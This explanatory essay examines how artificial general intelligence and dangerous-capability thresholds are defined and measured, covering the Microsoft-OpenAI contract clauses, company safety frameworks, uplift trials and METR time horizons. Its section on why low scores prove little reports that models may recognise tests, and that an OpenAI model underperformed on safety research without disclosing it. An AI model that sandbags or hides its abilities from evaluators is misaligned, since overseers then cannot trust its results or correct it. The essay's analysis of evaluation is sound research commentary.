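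The answer could also change after the system went on sale. If competition from it pushed the well-paid workers' wages down to $30,000, their work would make up only 30 percent of all wages, and the same system would no longer qualify by either count. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the further problem of whether anyone can measure such an ability before companies use the system. For example, a system might diagnose patients better than doctors do and still earn nothing from it because the law requires a doctor.

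The contract let OpenAI's board decide whether the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, according to a 2024 complaint by Musk that HackerNoon reposted. That gave OpenAI a way to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The risk probably seemed remote in 2019, but it grew as models improved and Microsoft's investment rose to about $13 billion. OpenAI also had reasons for restraint because it depended on Microsoft's money and data centers.

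If the board had declared AGI, Microsoft could have gone to court to argue that the system didn't meet the definition. Musk, an early donor who was not a party to the contract, made roughly the opposite complaint. He suggested that an OpenAI project called Q* might already be AGI, and objected that Microsoft kept its license because the board had not declared AGI. No court settled the point. In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

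### Able to earn $100 billion

A second agreement, from 2023, defined AGI by a sum of money instead of a comparison with human workers. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information on the agreement's terms. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors were entitled to receive, which was about $100 billion according to documents OpenAI gave investors.

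The $100 billion figure came from OpenAI's promises to its investors, whose returns it had capped, not from an estimate of what AGI would earn. Microsoft stood to receive much of the money. In planning documents from early 2023, it targeted a $92 billion return on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The test let Microsoft keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay its investors in full. OpenAI accepted a much harder test, presumably as one of the conditions of Microsoft's investment.

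The reported wording requires an ability to generate profits, not profits already earned. Earned profits appear in audited accounts, though OpenAI could delay them by spending more on research. An ability to earn them has to be forecast, and the result depends on the assumptions, especially the period covered. A product that makes $4 billion a year will make $100 billion in 25 years, so without a time limit almost any profitable product would qualify if customers kept buying it. With a one-year limit, hardly any company in history has had a product that would qualify.

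Whether a system counts as AGI under this contract depends on competition as much as on ability. Suppose an AI system saves businesses $200 billion a year and costs OpenAI $40 billion a year to run. If no rival has anything similar, OpenAI might charge $100 billion a year, keep $60 billion as profit and reach $100 billion in total profit in 20 months. If two rivals release equally good systems, the price might fall to $44 billion, leaving $4 billion a year in profit. The same system would then take 25 years to reach the total. A rival's product launch could therefore mean that a system that had qualified as AGI no longer does.

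Large profits don't require general intelligence either. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $161 billion in 2022, when oil prices were high. A very capable system can also lose money for years while its developer pays for the next one. O'Brien reports that OpenAI was still losing more than it made in June 2026 and hadn't said publicly when it expected a profit.

A lawsuit over this test would have come down to competing testimony from economists. OpenAI could have argued that it was losing money because it chose to keep prices low and invest heavily, and that its systems could generate $100 billion if it raised prices and cut investment. Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI would then lose customers and fall behind its rivals. Neither side could have proved its case from the accounts, because OpenAI would not have tried those prices and budgets.

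### Profit as a share of world output

Profit works better as a trigger when the aim is to share wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It measures those profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The threshold therefore rises with the world economy, much as the US merger thresholds rise with national output.

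World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates. Suppose a company pledges 1 percent of its yearly profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of any profit above that. The first bracket starts at $120 billion and the second at $1.2 trillion. If the company earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe:

1% × ($1,200 billion − $120 billion) = $10.8 billion

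20% × ($2,000 billion − $1,200 billion) = $160 billion

The total is $170.8 billion, about 8.5 percent of its profit. A company that earned $100 billion in one year would owe nothing, even though OpenAI's contract treated earning that amount in total as the mark of AGI.

The sliding scale also limits the consequences of mistakes. Aramco's profit in 2022 was about 0.16 percent of world output, so it would have entered the first bracket for reasons unrelated to AI, but would have owed only about $600 million. Under the 2023 agreement, by contrast, a small difference in estimated profit could have decided whether Microsoft kept or lost all its rights to new technology.

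A company can lower its profit by cutting prices, which would make $100 billion in profit a worse measure of what its technology can do. This matters less for the Windfall Clause, because lower prices pass some of the gains on to customers. Moving profit to a subsidiary that hasn't signed the pledge is a more serious problem, and the pledge would have to cover affiliates to prevent it.

The index also needs a precise definition. Economists often adjust world output for differences in local prices, and by that measure it exceeds $200 trillion, which would raise both thresholds by more than two thirds. Economic growth from AI could also raise them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he would judge AI by whether the world economy grows at 10 percent a year. At that rate, the $1.2 trillion threshold would double in a little over seven years.

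### A panel to check the claim

By 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman thought OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could achieve it. Late that year Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't much noticed, a claim that OpenAI alone would have judged under the old arrangement.

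The October 2025 agreement let OpenAI keep its power to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration. According to OpenAI (2025), if the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But it would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

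The revenue share gave OpenAI the clearest reason to seek a declaration. *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, verification two years early would save it $20 billion. The same agreement reduced the conflict by leaving Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI. For every dollar Microsoft lost in payments, its stake might gain about 27 cents in value.

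OpenAI got Microsoft's consent to convert into a more conventional company. It could have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft won the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds" well above the size of the leading systems of the time. The companies did not publish the thresholds, which were presumably ceilings. If so, more efficient training methods would have weakened them, as they weaken legal thresholds. The restriction gave OpenAI one reason to delay declaring AGI, since the declaration would end it.

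An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can't make a vague test precise. When an accountant settles a dispute over an earn-out, the contract normally specifies which sales to count. In February 2026 the two companies said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but they had not published it. The panel would have needed economists who could forecast prices and costs if the definition was still the profit test, or people who could test models on a wide range of jobs if it was the charter's comparison with human workers. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how the companies would choose the experts, how sure the panel had to be, or whether OpenAI could try again with its next model after a refusal.

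Each of those gaps could have led to a lawsuit. The losing side might have argued that a panel member was not independent, or that the panel had applied its own idea of AGI instead of the contract's. Even so, the panel was an improvement for Microsoft, which would otherwise have had to challenge OpenAI's declaration after the fact.

The Reuters column instead recommends fixing the problem by choosing an event that nobody can dispute. Its example is catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their agreement covered. Later bonds moved toward triggers that are easy to check, such as the wind speed at a named place. But a storm can destroy a city while the wind at that place stays just below the limit. The column also praises payments tied to drug approvals,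 though the sellers of Auris lost $300 million in damages over which approval route their contract named. Nobody has found a trigger for AGI that is as easy to check as wind speed.

### Fixed dates and a cap

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the test for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's board and later a panel were to decide, with fixed dates. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

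The partnership already had fixed dates. Microsoft (2025) said in January 2025 that its access to OpenAI's technology and the revenue share ran through 2030. The AGI clause mattered only if AGI came before then, so removing it took away the chance that AGI would end these arrangements early.

That chance had a price, and the two sides probably valued it differently. Suppose OpenAI owes $10 billion at the end of each of five years, but owes nothing more once the panel verifies AGI. If Microsoft puts the chance of verification at 5 percent in any given year, it expects:

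$10 billion × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ $43 billion

If OpenAI puts the chance at 40 percent, it expects to pay:

$10 billion × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ + 0.6⁵) ≈ $13.8 billion

On these figures, Microsoft would want at least $43 billion to give up the clause and OpenAI would offer at most $13.8 billion, so they could not agree on a fixed total by bargaining over the payments alone. Concessions on other terms could close the gap, and the April agreement contained several. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud company, and Microsoft stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Mary Jo Foley, 2026) quotes analysts who thought Microsoft could also offer customers the best models from several developers and might face less suspicion from regulators worried about customers being locked in.

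The cap is itself a threshold, but an ordinary one. The Information, citing one person who knew of the arrangement, put it at $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that total after $190 billion in revenue:

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion

The companies could still argue over which sales count or whether earlier payments use up part of the cap. Accountants and courts know how to handle such disputes, and neither side has to prove anything about intelligence.

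The new terms are more certain, but they abandon the clause's original purpose of keeping Microsoft from using AGI commercially. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it commercially for another four years, which the 2019 contract would have prevented. The October 2025 agreement had already removed most of that protection by extending Microsoft's license to models built after AGI.

### Amazon's $35 billion

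OpenAI may have agreed to a similar trigger with another investor before dropping the one in its Microsoft contract. In February 2026 Amazon promised to invest $50 billion, $15 billion up front and $35 billion later. While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), that the $35 billion might depend on an AGI milestone or on OpenAI going public. Amazon mentioned only "certain conditions" in its announcement.

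Amazon's securities filings confirm half of the report. GeekWire explains that Amazon can invest the remaining money at any time, but must do so if either of two events occurs. One is a listing. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon has five business days to pay. The filings redact the definition of that event. The obligation expires on December 31, 2028, or earlier if a separate cooperation agreement between the companies ends.

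Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". This doesn't rule out AGI as the hidden event, because Amazon's payment would *start* at the milestone, though GeekWire took the remark as a sign that the event was something else. The five-day deadline is better evidence against AGI, since two companies could hardly settle that quickly whether a model outperforms humans at most valuable work. A revenue figure or a finished data center would suit the deadline better. If the event was AGI, then for two months reaching it could have both ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft and brought in $35 billion from Amazon.

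A stock market listing is far easier to verify than AGI, though OpenAI controls its timing too. Once OpenAI has confidentially filed for a listing, it can notify Amazon, which then has to pay within four weeks of the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever is later. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had made the confidential filing, so it could send the notice without showing that its models had reached any level of ability.

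## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Microsoft and OpenAI gave up on defining the ability that would end parts of their contract, but the leading AI companies still use capability thresholds to decide how carefully to handle a model. Each publishes a safety framework that lists dangerous things a model might be able to do and the safeguards the company plans to apply once a model can do them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks.

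### The wording in three frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, is at version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in August 2026. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from OpenAI, describes a model at the High level as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a model at the Critical level as one that could open up new pathways.

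| Company | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them | No threshold | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed |
| OpenAI | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Critical: can, among other things, attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" through unknown flaws, without human help | Critical: among other tests, achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
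| Google | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at the same scale | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI |

The thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are defined in words. "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with the model than without it, but Google doesn't specify how much uplift would meet the threshold. Anthropic has a second, higher biological threshold for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. According to its footnotes, there might be hundreds of such experts, the attackers might have millions of dollars, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19. These figures describe the threat rather than a score that a model could reach on a test.

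Numbers appear only in the thresholds for AI research, and Google has none even there. Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one year. Its example starts with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing and get three times as much out of it:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

Doubled progress: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

A doubling in Anthropic's sense is 81-fold growth, where many readers would have guessed 18-fold. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation explains much of the increase. Although the number is exact, deciding whether the other conditions are met requires judgment.

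Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it restricts what its models will do in that area. In September 2026, it released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. Their *System Card* (2026) describes filters that block risky hacking requests in the general version. A company can adopt safeguards without a threshold, but outsiders then have no stated point at which to expect them.

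### Thresholds the law requires but doesn't set

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published plans how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute describes that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lets each developer decide what a model must be able to do before the risk becomes that large. New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's law, and the EU gets a similar result through a code of practice under the AI Act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three.

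Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its own safety framework, though it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A promise to act on "significant" help leaves more room to argue that it was kept than a promise to act when a model scores 70 percent on a named test. Anthropic states in a footnote to its policy that it handles the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in other documents, so the framework that outsiders usually discuss isn't necessarily the one a court would read.

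Before SB 53 passed, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) advised California, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, to pair compute thresholds with tests of capability. They thought capabilities tracked risk more closely than compute and would stay relevant for longer, but conceded that capabilities were harder to measure and define. SB 53 loosely pairs the two, since compute and revenue determine which companies must write a plan, and those companies write their own capability thresholds.

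### From a threat to a decision

A company has to decide whether a particular model meets a written threshold, such as one about weapons. Google first identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines the threshold as the smallest set of abilities needed for that harm. Its staff then build tests of those abilities. Testers cannot let a model help make a real weapon, so they generally use stand-ins such as exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks and simulated computer networks.

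The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Google tries to give the model suitable software and enough computing time, because people who misuse it will do the same. Google then compares the results with an "alert threshold", set below the actual capability threshold to leave time for a response. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the capability threshold and decide what to do. They may conclude that it is still far away and change the alert threshold.

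Errors can enter at each step. The exam questions may test book knowledge when the hard part of making a weapon is laboratory skill. If a model answers 33 of 50 questions correctly, its score of 66 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the test also can't show whether its true ability is above or below a cutoff of 70. Google accepts that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

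### Claude Opus 4 and the inability to rule it out

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, released on May 22, 2025, shows how a company can act without settling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a biological or similar weapon.

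One piece of evidence was an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who don't. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Those with ordinary internet access averaged 25 percent. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent:

63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

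The groups were small, and each average had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released the same day, raised the average to 42 percent, a ratio of 1.7. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with ordinary safeguards and Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models.

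This reverses the burden of proof, much as the EU's compute presumption does. It makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion in expected harm if the model had the ability. They are worth having if the chance that it does is above 0.5 percent. But Anthropic gave no probability. Being unable to rule out the ability could mean a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent one, so outsiders can infer little from the decision about how dangerous Opus 4 was.

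The safeguards included filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's parameters. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to defend against. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the biological threat it had in mind involved many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. That reasoning may well be right, but the change shows that the consequences of crossing a threshold can change while the threshold stays the same.

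### How Anthropic and OpenAI judged later models

By September 2026 Anthropic no longer treated the lower biological threshold as an open question. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. Uncertainty did not trigger stronger safeguards this time, as it had in 2025. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic currently plans to address the higher threshold mostly by extending the ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request.

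The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, included an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. Their estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, had been 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and agrees that the model was below the higher threshold, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have put it above.

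OpenAI made its own "cannot rule out" decision about cyberattacks in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, isolated its testing environments and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. These were partly new decisions, because the April 2025 version of the company's framework specified what the High level would trigger but not yet what Critical would, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

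The one threshold Anthropic had expressed as a speed-up caused the most disagreement. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. When the factor is this close to 2, a small change in the baseline can determine whether it falls above or below. For example, if an index of ability used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 29.5, the factor is 1.97. If the old pace was really 14.5 points, the factor is 2.03, which is more than a doubling.

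In November METR published a broader study, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to that summary, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If a normal year brings 9-fold growth, as in Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to annual growth of 17-fold to 729-fold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it as of mid-July.

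On November 9, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 stated that the company didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall pace. The statements are compatible because the policy counts doubled progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Zinner defends that wording, arguing that test results lag behind the research that produced them. But Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

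The consequences of crossing the threshold are also unclear. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Apparently Anthropic can cross that threshold as a company even if none of its current models does. Anthropic had already rewritten the threshold's definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes steady progress, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

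### METR's time horizon

A common unit of ability would make such decisions easier to compare. The best attempt so far is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can do take people. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

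To find that point, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If a model has a horizon of 8 hours and b is 1, it should complete 80 percent of 2-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. Its "80 percent time horizon" would therefore be only 2 hours, so a law written in these units would have to specify how reliable a model must be.

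The unit allows comparisons between very different models. The newsletter Understanding AI put GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds and GPT-5 at about three hours, and called the tasks GPT-5 could do 5,400 times "harder". That figure is the ratio of the two times and does not measure difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that, in results from 26 models on 228 tasks, difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

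The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the growth rate changed by less than 10 percent. But if the recorded times were all too high or all too low by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

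In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, nobody could have said with confidence which side of it the model was on.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about 7 months in METR's original data. That is about tenfold growth a year, up from a little over threefold. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. They also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization. Because horizons are based on how long tasks take people, they are hard to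 extend beyond the abilities of the people who were timed.

Those results come mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on some of METR's other tasks, which call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that time horizons overstate what models can do in real jobs. He compared time horizons estimated from models' general test scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, using an 80 percent success rate. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

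A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the November rate. The statistical error, a factor of 2.3, equals only about four months, so the choice of tasks matters more. None of the three frameworks sets a threshold in hours, and these results suggest that such a threshold would need to specify the tasks as well as the number of hours.

### Why a low score proves little

A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability almost certainly has some of that ability, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may not have managed to bring it out. So companies keep finding that they can't rule an ability out.

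A test also becomes less useful when it is saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right, because it can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide because METR had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. A saturated test of biology questions shows a company only that the model passed that test, and the company then has to build a harder one or decide without it. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

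Scores also depend on prompting and tools. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 10 percent of attempts. Someone who lets it try 20 times will succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A tester who allows one attempt would call the model weak, but an attacker willing to try repeatedly would find it very useful. The gain from repeated attempts depends on how quickly and easily the attacker can tell a success from a failure, which is easy for a computer attack but slow for a biological experiment. Google notes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to bring out an ability, and that it must allow for this. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder at that than Google itself. For that threshold, it can use records of its own progress as evidence.

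The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI has made deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, one of its research areas. In November 2026 the company reported that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

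### Margins, outside evaluators and trials with people

One way to deal with weak tests is to act early. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer large enough that a model judged safe would still be safe after a sixfold increase in effective compute. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, that increase takes about ten months. At 81-fold yearly growth, which counts as doubled progress, it takes about five. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it considered the science of testing too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Google still uses a buffer and plans to test more often if progress makes it too small. This is better than having no buffer, but outsiders can't check it because Google doesn't state its size.

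Companies also invite outside evaluators, as the planned AGI panel would have done. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use licensed organizations for this. Evaluators' access limits what they can find. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 tests, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 in much the same way and, in its summary (2026), thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, again with some uncertainty.

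METR got much more information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Even with full access, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside evaluator can correct for a company's bias, but it has to use the same tests and apply the same vague threshold.

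Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the biological thresholds describe, because they show what people can do with a model. They need a fixed baseline, because if each new model were compared with the previous one, every increase might look harmless even as the total uplift grew. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and the baseline for Anthropic's threshold on new weapons appears to be a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines get harder to recreate each year, since people who have used AI throughout their training can't easily serve as a control group without it.

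The trials are also small and slow. Anthropic's 2025 trial assessed written plans, and turning a good plan into a weapon would still take much more work. Its exercise for Mythos 5.2 relied on participants' and graders' opinions of what would have been possible without the model, which takes fewer resources than running a control group but is more prone to error. A trial with hundreds of people working in real laboratories would be more convincing, but it could take months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the results might apply to a model it had already replaced.

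### Risk tiers and forecasts in the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes these company thresholds part of how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter must define "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk, based at least partly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the company's model has reached. This prevents a signatory from running out of thresholds once a model reaches the top level of its framework. But the code doesn't set the levels of these tiers, so two companies can put the same model in different tiers.

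Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. The forecast gives a company time to prepare safeguards, and the regulator can later compare it with what happened.

Forecasts of ability can go wrong quickly, though. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original guess, although METR had since changed the tasks. Even her January range was wide for planning. At the November rate of growth, a horizon takes about five months to go from 15 hours to 40, so a company that needed all five months to prepare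 its safeguards would have had to start when the horizon reached 15 hours.
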